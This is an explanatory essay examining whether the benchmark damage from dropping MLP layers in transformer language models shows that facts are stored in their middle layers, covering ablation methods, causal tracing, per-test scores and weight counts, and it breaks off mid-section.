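# Does the damage from removing MLP layers show that language models store facts in their middle layers?

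## What it means to remove a layer and to store a fact

A transformer language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. It is a stack of blocks, usually a few dozen, and each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer" or FFN) transforms the vector at each position separately. Papers sometimes call the whole block a layer, but here "layer" always means either an attention layer or an MLP layer.

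Researchers have reported that deleting whole MLP layers from a trained model lowers its test scores more than deleting attention layers does. They have also traced how models complete factual sentences to MLP layers around the middle of the stack. People often combine these findings to conclude that the middle MLP layers store the facts, and that a model without them does badly because its facts are gone. This explanation may be right, but "removing a layer" and "storing a fact" are both less clear than they sound, and we need to define them before we can test it.

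### A block is two additions

At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. With h for the stream, one block does this:

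h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

The second line starts from h as the first line left it. The only other step in the block is layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each layer and doesn't matter for the argument. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Because each step only adds, the steps unroll into one long sum. Let a₁ be the output of the first attention layer, m₁ the output of the first MLP layer, and so on. The stream after L blocks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, is the token's starting vector plus everything that any layer has contributed since:

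h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

If we delete the MLP layer of block 7, the sum has one term fewer, but block 8 still receives a vector of the usual length containing every earlier contribution, so the program still runs. This works only because a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains in describing the residual stream. If each layer received only the previous layer's output, removing one would leave the next without input. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) rely on this when they drop MLP layers in *What Matters in Transformers?* They remove the layer together with its normalisation step, and the input passes through unchanged. From here on, "dropping" a layer means removing it in this way at every position of every text.

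The terms of the sum depend on each other. m₈ is a function of the stream at block 8, which includes m₇, so removing m₇ changes every later term too. A lower test score therefore reflects both the loss of m₇'s own contribution and whatever goes wrong in later layers when their input no longer resembles anything from training.

### Inside the MLP layer

In its classic form the MLP layer is two matrices with a nonlinear step between them:

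MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the vector into one that is typically four times as long, and each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. The function σ then acts on each neuron separately. In the original transformer, it sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W₂ returns the result to the stream's length, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Without σ, the two matrices would reduce to a single matrix. The function also lets a neuron stay at zero for most inputs and become active for a few.

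That on-off behaviour makes it natural to think of the layer as a memory. Each row of W₁ can be read as a pattern to match, and the corresponding column of W₂ as the vector to add when that pattern appears. But the same arithmetic could just as well mark a word as plural or keep the stream in a range that later layers can use, so the formula alone doesn't establish that the layer is a memory.

Newer models vary the design. Llama 3 uses a gated MLP with a third matrix, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many smaller MLPs. In all these designs, MLP layers usually contain most of a model's parameters, so removing one MLP layer usually removes more parameters than removing one attention layer, which matters when comparing the damage from the two.

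### Zero, average, or another input's value

Ablation means overwriting a component's output and seeing what the model then does worse. The choice of replacement matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual options. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text.

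Suppose one number in an MLP layer's output averages 10 over all texts, but is 10.3 when the text is about the Space Needle and 9.8 when it is about the Louvre. The number carries information about the landmark only through these small differences from 10. On the Space Needle text, mean ablation sets the number to 10, which removes only the information about the landmark. Resampling from the Louvre text sets it to 9.8, which gives later layers information about the wrong landmark. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which removes the information about the landmark and also a constant 10 that was present on every text during training. Later layers may depend on that constant for reasons unrelated to landmarks.

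Dropping a layer is the same as zero ablation at every position, because a layer that outputs zero adds nothing to the stream. This is the natural choice for someone who wants a smaller, faster model, but it is a crude measurement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value that may not be neutral for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zeros with averages as replacement values when cutting a model down to the parts that one task needs. With zeros, the smaller model had to keep more parts to perform well.

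*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component's output. This constant can't do more harm than zero or the mean, and in practice it did much less. So part of the damage from zeroing a component comes from the choice of zero, and the drop in a benchmark score after removing a layer may overstate what the layer contributed.

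### What counts as a fact

The standard example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). A GPT model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" will continue with "Seattle". The paper treats the fact as a triple of subject (Space Needle), relation (located in) and object (Seattle). A factual association is a triple that the model can complete when a prompt supplies the first two parts. This definition doesn't require the model to believe or understand the fact.

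The word "Seattle" doesn't appear in that prompt, so the link between the tower and the city must come from the weights, the numbers set during training. Another prompt might contain a made-up passage saying that the Harlow Tower stands in Leeds, followed by a question about where the tower is. The weights don't hold that fact, but the model can still answer because attention layers move information between positions and can carry "Leeds" forward from the passage. If a damaged model gets the Harlow Tower wrong, then, it hasn't lost a stored fact.

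The tests that researchers run on damaged models differ a great deal on exactly this point.

| Test | The task | Where the answer has to come from |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick one of four answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional | Mostly the weights, often with reasoning on top |
| ARC | Pick the right answer to a school science question; the harder part is ARC-Challenge | The weights, plus some reasoning |
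| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday scene | General sense of language and situations |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about an accompanying passage | Mostly the passage |
| TriviaQA | Write a short answer to a trivia question | The weights, if the tester supplies no documents |
| GSM8K | Solve a school maths word problem in several steps | The numbers in the problem, plus calculation |
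| CounterFact | Complete a statement that has a true object and a false rival, such as Seattle and Paris; Meng and colleagues made it to test edits to a model's facts | The weights |

TriviaQA without documents and the true statements in CounterFact come closest to testing pure recall, while BoolQ and GSM8K are far from it. A model with no relevant knowledge can still guess about a quarter of four-option questions and half of yes-or-no questions correctly. A score can also fall because the damaged model no longer follows the question or can't produce an answer in the expected form.

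### Needed, informative, or storing

Suppose a model stops outputting "Seattle" when a certain MLP layer is removed. People describe this kind of result in at least three non-equivalent ways, often within one paragraph.

The weakest claim is that the model needs the layer to produce the answer, and removal tests this directly. But a layer can be necessary without storing the fact, much as a fuse is necessary for a radio to play music but doesn't store the music. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose correct continuation is "Rome". The model's internal states on that prompt reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Disturbing any of this information may stop the model from answering "Rome".

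A stronger claim is that the layer *carries the information* the answer depends on. To test this, researchers change that information and keep everything else fixed. They can swap in the layer's output from a prompt about the Louvre and see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". They can also use causal tracing, in which they scramble the subject's name, restore one internal state from the unscrambled prompt, and see how far the right answer recovers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes causal tracing as resting almost wholly on use, meaning what the rest of the network does with a state.

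Restoring a layer's clean state can bring back the correct answer without showing that the layer stores the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean state from a late layer already includes the results of earlier layers. If an attention layer near the top has just copied "Seattle" to the end of the prompt, restoring its output will bring the answer back, even though that layer only copied the city's name.

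The strongest claim is that the layer's *weights hold the fact*. It concerns W₁ and W₂, and is true or false even when the model isn't running. Meng and colleagues test it separately from recall by rewriting one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model associates the Space Needle with Paris. This edit shows that the layer can hold such a link, but not that it held the original one. There is reason to doubt that it did, since *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best layer to edit had little to do with the layer that causal tracing picked out.

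Some papers are careful about the difference. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) makes only temporary changes to a model's internal states and limits its conclusions to how the model accesses an entity during recall. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) patches internal states between true and false statements and, less cautiously, infers that some knowledge is stored in the layers where patching has a large effect.

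A layer can also store a fact without being needed for the answer. If two layers each hold the same link and either one is enough, removing only one doesn't change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR arrangement, and experiments that remove one component at a time will miss it.

Even the weak claim needs a comparison before it says anything about facts in particular. Barez and colleagues propose a measure that they call specificity:

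specificity = |effect on the target ability| ÷ sum of |effects| on the target and on a set of control abilities

In another invented example, removing one layer lowers scores by 12 points on recall, 1 on arithmetic and 2 on reading. Specificity for recall is then 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8, and the layer seems to do something special for facts. If removing a different layer lowers the same scores by 12, 12 and 24 points, specificity is 12 ÷ 48, or 0.25, so recall accounts for less than an even third of the total loss. Because recall falls by 12 points in both cases, a paper that reported only the recall score would make the two layers look the same.

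### The inference in premises

Written out, the popular story is short:

1. Dropping MLP layers lowers benchmark scores more than dropping the same number of attention layers.
2. MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts.
3. Therefore, the damage from dropping MLP layers is lost facts.

A main source for the first premise is the work of He and colleagues, and for the second, the work of Meng and colleagues. Newer support for the second comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applied causal tracing to four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right as GPT models do. It found a similar early-to-middle site, mainly in the MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

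Grant both premises. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the argument needs three more that its users rarely state:

4. *The same layers are meant.* The MLP layers that researchers drop must be the ones that recall facts. If the dropped layers sit elsewhere in the stack, the two findings are about different parts of the model.
5. *Facts are what is lost.* The damaged model must do worse on stored facts than on comparable tasks that don't depend on them. If reading and arithmetic fall just as far, "lost facts" is the wrong description of the damage.
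6. *A loss on removal shows storage.* The step from "the answer needs this layer" to "this layer's weights hold the fact" must be sound. Benchmark scores after a deletion can't establish this premise, however large the drop, because a layer that merely prepares the input for later layers would produce a drop as well.

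## What happens to benchmark scores when MLP or attention layers are dropped

The first premise rests mainly on two papers from 2024. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) dropped layers from the two smaller Llama-2 models, and He and colleagues (2024) did the same with Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models. Both groups wanted to make models faster, not to find where they store facts, so they used the standard benchmarks of the time. The average scores support the premise well for these models, but the individual test scores and the sizes of the layers make the premise much harder to interpret.

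### How the layers were chosen

Tyukin and colleagues skipped the last *k* attention layers, MLP layers or whole blocks, so that 90%, 75% or 66% of that kind remained.

He and colleagues instead gave every layer an importance score. If x is the stream going into a layer and f(x) is what the layer adds, the score is

S = 1 − cosine similarity of x and x + f(x)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer's score is 1 minus the similarity between the stream before and after it, so a layer that hardly turns the stream scores close to 0. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream, the score is about 0.005 when that vector is a tenth as long as the stream and about 0.11 when it is half as long. He and colleagues averaged the scores over 256 samples of ordinary web text, ranked the layers once, and dropped the lowest scorers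 without any retraining. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) had already used the same similarity to pick whole blocks for removal.

The score takes little compute, but it is only a guess at which layers the model can do without. It ignores length, so a layer that lengthened the stream without changing its direction would score zero, however much it added. To rank attention layers, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) partly correct for this in *From Layers to Submodules* by multiplying the score by the relative length of what the layer adds. Neither version measures whether later layers use the change. In the earlier Space Needle example, the difference between 10 and 10.3 carried the information about the landmark, and a layer that made only such small changes would look dispensable.

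Both rules mostly remove layers from the deeper part of the stack, which may not be where causal tracing finds its effect.

### The averages

Shwai He and colleagues averaged scores on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, BoolQ, OpenBookQA (school science), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and WinoGrande (which noun a pronoun refers to). Llama-2-13B, which has 40 blocks, averaged 68.2 with all its layers. Its average fell to 61.9 when eight MLP layers were removed, but only to 68.1 when eight attention layers were removed instead. Mistral-7B, which has 32 blocks, fell from 70.3 to 53.4 without eight MLP layers and to 69.8 without eight attention layers. Llama-2-70B, which has 80 blocks, fell 2.4 points, from 73.9 to 71.5, without half its attention layers.

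Dropping MLP layers also lowers scores more than dropping attention layers under a cruder rule, which removes the last third of the layers of one type. Tyukin and colleagues averaged scores on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Llama-2-7B's average fell from 54.3 to 43.4 without the MLP layers and to 52.5 without the attention layers. The 13B model's average fell from 58.5 to 48.2 without the MLP layers and to 56.8 without the attention layers.

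The paper has two problems in its reported results. The text gives a 13.1% decrease from dropping the MLP layers, but the 13B model's scores fall by 10.3 points. Dropping the last third of whole blocks lowers the score by 13.1 points, from 58.5 to 45.4, so the figure was probably taken from that result by mistake. In the variant that keeps the last layer, the ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores for dropping MLP layers are identical, to the decimal and in every row, to those for dropping whole blocks. Two differently damaged models are unlikely to match so exactly, so this looks like a copying error, and those scores shouldn't be used as evidence.

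### Attention layers are needed too

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation for why so many attention layers can be removed. An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, and some heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. The paper treats these heads as dumping grounds for superfluous attention, which would explain why removing them does little harm.

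But removing enough layers does hurt scores, and the drop can be sudden. Llama-3-8B has 32 attention layers and scores 65.5 on MMLU. It still scores 63.9 with 12 of them removed, but 38.2 with 16 removed and 23.0 with 20 removed, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The small losses also depend on picking the right layers. He and colleagues compared their choice with random choice on Mistral-7B, which averages 67.0 on MMLU, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande with all its layers. The average is 66.9 without the eight lowest-scoring attention layers, but 49.6 without eight random ones and 39.4 without 12 random ones. Dropping just four random attention layers lowers it to 61.5, which is a bigger loss than dropping the four lowest-scoring *MLP* layers causes (64.2).

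The same is true among MLP layers. He and colleagues also tried a faulty version of their score, which compares a layer's input with its own output and leaves out the residual stream that the output is added to. On Llama-2-13B, dropping four of the 40 MLP layers using the proper score lowers the average on four tests from 65.0 to 64.5. Dropping four using the faulty score lowers it to 31.2, about the same as guessing, which would average 31.25 because three of the tests have four options and one has two.

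This probably helps to explain a contradiction in the literature. He and colleagues found that removing four MLP layers from Mistral-7B lowered its MMLU score only from 62.5 to 61.7. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's score fell below 30 when Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues removed four MLP layers in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (2024). Siddiqui and colleagues compared several measures of layer importance and found that some gave better performance on one task but worse performance on another, so a different choice of layers is the likely cause. The two groups agree about attention layers. Siddiqui and colleagues removed up to a third of Mistral's without any loss on MMLU.

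The damage also depends on the task. In a long-prompt test by He and colleagues, Llama-2-7B sorted banking queries into 77 categories after seeing examples of each. The intact model averaged 65.6 across prompt lengths, compared with 48.0 without eight attention layers and 39.0 without eight MLP layers. Removing MLP layers still does more damage, but the 17.6-point loss from removing attention layers is much larger than the half-point Mistral loses on the usual benchmarks when the same number are removed. The MLP result also fits poorly with the memory explanation, because the examples that define the categories are in the prompt.

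Dropping attention layers can also do more damage than dropping MLP layers. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) dropped layers from E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B that turns text into vectors so that a search engine can match queries to documents. The model's retrieval scores fell almost to zero on several datasets when it lost 16 attention layers, but it remained moderately effective on many datasets when it lost 16 MLP layers instead.

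### Newer models

On models from 2025 and 2026, researchers have repeated the attention experiments more thoroughly than the MLP experiments. Tropeano and colleagues applied the method of He and colleagues to five models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 36 blocks each. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time. They didn't remove MLP layers because earlier papers had reported such large losses that they saw little point in studying the damaged models. That was reasonable for a study of explanations and confidence, but it means their work doesn't test whether removing MLP layers harms Qwen3 more than removing attention layers does.

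Qwen3 models tolerate the loss of attention layers less well than Llama-3-8B. Removing 12 attention layers lowers Llama-3-8B's score on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC science questions, from 81.5 to 78.1. The same removal lowers Qwen3-8B from 83.5 to 63.2 and Qwen3-4B from 80.5 to 63.5, even though 12 is a smaller share of their layers. With only eight removed, Llama-3-8B loses 0.9 points, Qwen3-8B 5.6 and Qwen3-4B 7.0. Claims that a third of the attention layers can be removed without hurting performance come from older models and don't hold for Qwen3.

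Some indirect evidence from newer models suggests that MLP layers matter more than attention layers. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for the part of a model that can do one task on its own. In one search on Llama-3.1-8B, the method kept the MLP layer in 13 of the first 15 blocks and the attention layer in only four. However, it kept only some of the neurons in each of those MLP layers.

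Hybrid models replace most attention layers with layers that move information along the text with less compute, such as Mamba layers. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) removed layers one at a time from a hybrid model, Nemotron-H 8B, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The first attention layer was among the least important in the model, but the other attention layers were more important than their neighbours. Perhaps attention layers look redundant in ordinary transformers because there are so many of them.

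Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, compared removing each kind of component with removing the same number of units at random, a control that most of this work lacks. Their small Qwen3.5 model has 24 blocks, six of which use ordinary attention. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks was 21.0% without those six blocks and 20.6% without six random blocks. These scores are too close to guessing to tell much apart, and the intervention also removes each block's MLP layer, so it can't compare attention with MLP layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is more informative, and the position of the removed blocks affected it far more than their type. It rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention blocks. It averaged about 350 in four of the five random trials, but reached 204,370 in the other, which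 removed the first block.

### Reading the scores test by test

The averages hide very uneven damage. These are some of the scores that He and colleagues report:

| Model | Layers dropped | Average of eight tests | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | none | 68.2 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| | 8 MLP | 61.9 | 54.5 | 49.2 | 75.6 | 63.4 |
| | 16 attention | 66.1 | 48.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 | 79.2 |
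| Mistral-7B | none | 70.3 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| | 4 MLP | 66.9 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| | 8 MLP | 53.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 33.6 | 71.8 |
| | 12 attention | 67.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | none | 73.9 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| | 8 MLP | 72.5 | 68.7 | 64.4 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| | 16 MLP | 65.9 | 69.1 | 57.5 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| | 32 MLP | 55.7 | 59.8 | 40.6 | 64.2 | 61.9 |
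| | 40 attention | 71.5 | 66.2 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| | 48 attention | 66.9 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 73.7 |

Removing 16 MLP layers from Llama-2-70B lowers its average benchmark score by eight points. Nearly half of that decline comes from BoolQ, where the answer is mostly in the accompanying passage and the score falls from 83.8 to 53.6. The MMLU score rises from 68.5 to 69.1, a change small enough to be noise. This result would be very strange if the removed layers had held the model's facts, because removing them hurt reading comprehension but not performance on MMLU's exam questions.

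I wouldn't be a safe inference that the model has forgotten how to read, either.

The answer to about 62% of BoolQ's questions is "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would beat the model's score of 53.6 with 16 MLP layers removed. With 32 removed, the score goes back up to 61.9. The damage probably changed how often the model answers "yes", since removing more layers can't have restored its ability to read.

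Mistral-7B shows a different weakness when eight of its MLP layers are dropped. Its MMLU score falls from 62.5 to 53.3 and its HellaSwag score from 83.2 to 33.6. Guessing gives 25 on both, so the model keeps about 75% of its margin over guessing on MMLU and about 15% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, which depends little on stored facts.

Tyukin and colleagues got a similar split with their simpler rule. Removing the last third of Llama-2-7B's MLP layers lowered its HellaSwag score from 78.6 to 52.5, but its MMLU score only from 46.6 to 43.9. Removing the last third of its attention layers instead left HellaSwag at 77.0 and lowered MMLU to 39.4. The 13B model's MMLU score also fell further without the attention layers, from 55.4 to 51.3, than without the MLP layers, where it was 53.4. If MMLU were the measure of stored facts, these results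 would imply that the facts are in the attention layers.

### Why MMLU is a poor test of facts

That conclusion would be too quick, because MMLU measures recall badly.

The benchmark is multiple-choice, so a model that could no longer produce "Seattle" unprompted might still choose it over three wrong cities, and the score could miss the weakened memory. The benchmark also mixes subjects. Some history questions need little except recall, while abstract algebra needs a lot of reasoning, and one overall score can't separate the two.

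The scoring method may matter even more. In the usual setup, the model reads a question with four lettered options, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. To answer "C", the model has to connect its preferred option with that option's letter, which requires attention layers to move information between positions. When MMLU scores collapse after attention layers are removed, the model may still have the fact but be unable to match it to the right letter. Llama-3-8B fits this reading. With 16 attention layers removed, it keeps about a third of its margin over guessing on MMLU and about four fifths on HellaSwag.

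HellaSwag and ARC are usually scored differently from MMLU, by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, so the model needs good estimates for whole strings of words. Damage that makes all word probabilities less accurate could therefore lower these scores a lot while barely affecting the choice between four letters. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found this split when removing whole blocks. MMLU and BoolQ withstood a lot of pruning, while next-token prediction got steadily worse and any amount of pruning harmed HellaSwag and GSM8K. The paper concludes that shallow layers probably store knowledge and deeper ones do higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning. But BoolQ supplies a passage to read, and both it and MMLU have short answers, so the test format explains the split about as well.

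Scores are also less steady on tests with short answers. Tropeano and colleagues found that as they removed attention layers, accuracy moved up and down on most tests with short labels but not on those with longer ones. BoolQ was an exception. Removing a single attention layer raised Llama-2-7B's score on a film-review test from 62.3 to 78.0. They suggest that noise averages out over a longer answer. They didn't test MMLU, but its scores can also fluctuate. Llama-2-13B scores 48.2 without 16 attention layers and 51.5 without 20.

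In a newer paper, *Minitron-SSM*, researchers pruned the least important layers of Nemotron-H 8B, then retrained the smaller model on 126 billion tokens with the original model as its teacher. Its scores barely changed on core-knowledge benchmarks but fell significantly on maths and coding. This looks like better evidence that knowledge survives pruning, but the model may have relearned some of it during retraining. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare tests in which the model must produce the fact itself with equally difficult tests that need no stored facts.

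### Counting weights instead of layers

So far one dropped MLP layer has counted the same as one dropped attention layer, although the MLP layer is much bigger. In Llama-2-7B the stream has 4,096 entries. An attention layer has four square matrices of that width, and the gated MLP layer has three matrices between 4,096 and 11,008:

attention: 4 × 4096 × 4096 ≈ 67 million weights

MLP: 3 × 4096 × 11,008 ≈ 135 million weights

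The MLP layer is twice as large. In Mistral-7B the gap is wider, because groups of four attention heads share two of the matrices, which shrinks those two to a quarter of their size, and because the MLP layer is wider:

attention: (2 × 4096 × 4096) + (2 × 4096 × 1024) ≈ 42 million weights

MLP: 3 × 4096 × 14,336 ≈ 176 million weights

Eight MLP layers of Mistral-7B contain about 1.41 billion weights, 4.2 times as many as eight attention layers. The scores of 53.4 without eight MLP layers and 69.8 without eight attention layers therefore come from removing very different numbers of weights. No experiment on Mistral could match the MLP removal by dropping attention layers, because all 32 of them together contain only about 1.34 billion weights.

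In the smaller Llama-2 models, dropping MLP layers still does more damage than dropping attention layers when the comparison counts weights instead of layers, which is fairer. In Llama-2-13B, 16 attention layers and eight MLP layers each contain about 1.7 billion weights. Dropping the attention layers lowers scores by 2.1 points on average, and dropping the MLP layers lowers them by 6.3. The MLP loss is three times as large, but the gap is far smaller than when eight layers of each type are dropped (0.1 points for attention and 6.3 for MLP). In Llama-2-7B, removing the last tenth of the MLP layers, roughly 400 million weights, lowers scores by 3.3 points, while removing the last third of the attention layers, over 700 million weights, lowers them by 1.8.

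In the models with shared attention matrices the asymmetry mostly disappears. Dropping 12 attention layers from Mistral-7B removes about 500 million weights and costs 3.0 points. Dropping four MLP layers removes about 700 million and costs 3.4. Per weight, attention comes out slightly *more* important here. Llama-2-70B has about 151 million weights in an attention layer and 705 million in an MLP layer, and it gives a similar result:

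| Dropped from Llama-2-70B | Weights removed | Loss in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attention layers | 4.8 billion | 0.1 |
| 8 MLP layers | 5.6 billion | 1.4 |
| 40 attention layers | 6.0 billion | 2.4 |
| 48 attention layers | 7.2 billion | 7.0 |
| 16 MLP layers | 11.3 billion | 8.0 |

These comparisons are rough, because they cover only a handful of settings on a few models, and because losses don't grow in proportion to the number of layers removed, so dividing points lost by weights removed can mislead. They still matter for the memory explanation, though an engineer who wants a faster model can ignore them, since attention layers take up a lot of running time for their size. If facts are in the weights, a component with four times as many weights has room for more facts, and more of everything else. We would therefore expect a bigger loss from removing it even if MLP weights had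 no special connection with facts.

Counting weights doesn't fix a second mismatch. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that in many middle and late blocks, the attention layers have far lower importance scores than the MLP layers next to them. Removing the eight lowest-scoring attention layers therefore changes the stream less than removing the eight lowest-scoring MLP layers, so later layers receive input closer to normal. Testing whether the *kind* of layer matters would require comparing attention and MLP layers whose removal disturbs the stream equally, which neither of the 2024 papers does.

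MLP layers also seem harder to imitate than attention layers. Cunegatti and colleagues replaced layers of both kinds in ten models with fitted linear maps. The maps for attention layers use only 256 directions of the residual stream, while those for MLP layers use up to 4,096. With a quarter of each kind of layer replaced, the instruction-tuned models kept 84.6% of their original accuracy on average. The maps seem unlikely to restore many individual facts, because the researchers fitted them to general text and each map is far smaller than the MLP layer it replaces.

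## The view that the damage is lost factual memory

The size of MLP layers may partly explain why removing them hurts performance, but many researchers would give a more direct reason. They hold that MLP layers store a model's facts, and that attention layers mostly move those facts to where they are used. On this view, a model performs badly without some of its MLP layers because it has lost some of those facts.

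The evidence for this view comes mainly from experiments in which researchers tried to find out where in the network a fact like the Space Needle's location is stored, and whether they could change the stored fact. These experiments did not study the effect of dropping layers.

### Keys and values

The idea of the MLP layer as a memory took its current form in work by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out the constants, they wrote the layer as a sum over its neurons:

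MLP(h) = σ(k₁·h) v₁ + σ(k₂·h) v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·h) vₙ

Here kᵢ, called a "key", is row i of W₁, the pattern that neuron i matches. The "value" vᵢ is column i of W₂, and the layer adds more of it when the match is closer. This is almost the formula of a "neural memory", an earlier design for storing pairs of keys and values. The only difference is that a neural memory scales its weights to sum to one.

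Geva and colleagues studied what activates the keys in a trained model. The model had 16 blocks, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten keys per layer at random and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared, and found one or more for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". From the tenth layer upwards the patterns were more often about meaning, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

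The evidence about the values is weaker. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix shows which token it makes most likely. If keys and values work as pairs, that token should be the one that came next in the text that best matches the key. In the first ten layers this almost never happened. In the upper layers it happened for at most 3.5% of neurons, though chance would give only 0.0004%. The lower layers may write their output in a form that the output matrix can't decode, so this method could miss what they store.

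*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still offers "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer. But most of the associations that Geva and colleagues found aren't facts in the sense of subject, relation and object. One value promotes "each", and its key responds to a sentence about bees and wasps that resemble each other. This association is a pattern of English usage, and a model that lost it would write worse without losing any facts about wasps. They also found that a typical text activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token wasn't the one ranked highest by any single value. So if the layer does store facts, we shouldn't expect to find one per neuron.

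### Causal tracing, run by run

Meng and colleagues looked specifically for facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and ran each one through it in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save the stream at every position after every block, and note the probability P of the right answer, "Seattle".
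2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model can still read "is in downtown" but can hardly tell what is there. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P\*.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one position and after one block they overwrite the stream with the vector saved from the clean run. The model then continues as normal and gives "Seattle" the probability P\*\*.

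Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect = P\*\* − P\*

The total effect is how much the noise hurts. The indirect effect is how much of that harm one clean vector undoes.

On average P was 27.0% and P\* about 8.5%, and the paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The most effective single state in the middle of the network was the one at the last token of the subject after block 15, counting from zero. Restoring it recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the total. (The paper's appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after this restoration, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points. The same 15.0% appears there for a different measurement, so it may be a copying error.)

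States at the end of the prompt in the last few blocks also brought the answer back, as expected, because the model is about to output it. The effect at the subject is more interesting because GPT models process text from left to right, so the stream at the word "Needle" is computed without "is in downtown". It must therefore contain general information about the Space Needle, from which the model later extracts the relevant part, rather than an answer to the question.

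Meng and colleagues then asked which layers put that information there. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers of the same type at once. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP layers centred on block 17 recovered 6.6 points, while restoring the best ten attention layers recovered 1.6. People usually have this comparison in mind when they say that causal tracing points to the MLP layers. It covers ten layers at a time, about a fifth of the network, and doesn't single out any one of them.

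The MLP result also applies only at the subject. At the last token of the prompt, the attention layers matter more. Restoring ten of them around block 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%, a gain of about eight points, which is slightly more than the gain from restoring MLP layers at the subject. So tracing by itself doesn't rank MLP layers above attention layers. In the memory view, the MLP layers rank higher because the late attention layers are copying information that the MLP layers had already supplied.

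The average pattern also has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", presumably because the first word is enough to identify the maker.

### Cutting the MLP layers out of the path

A restored state may help because it already contains the information about the subject, or because it lets later MLP layers look that information up. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues modified the restored run. They recorded each MLP layer's output at the subject's last token in the corrupted run. Then they restored one clean state at that token, as before, but held the MLP outputs there at the recorded values.

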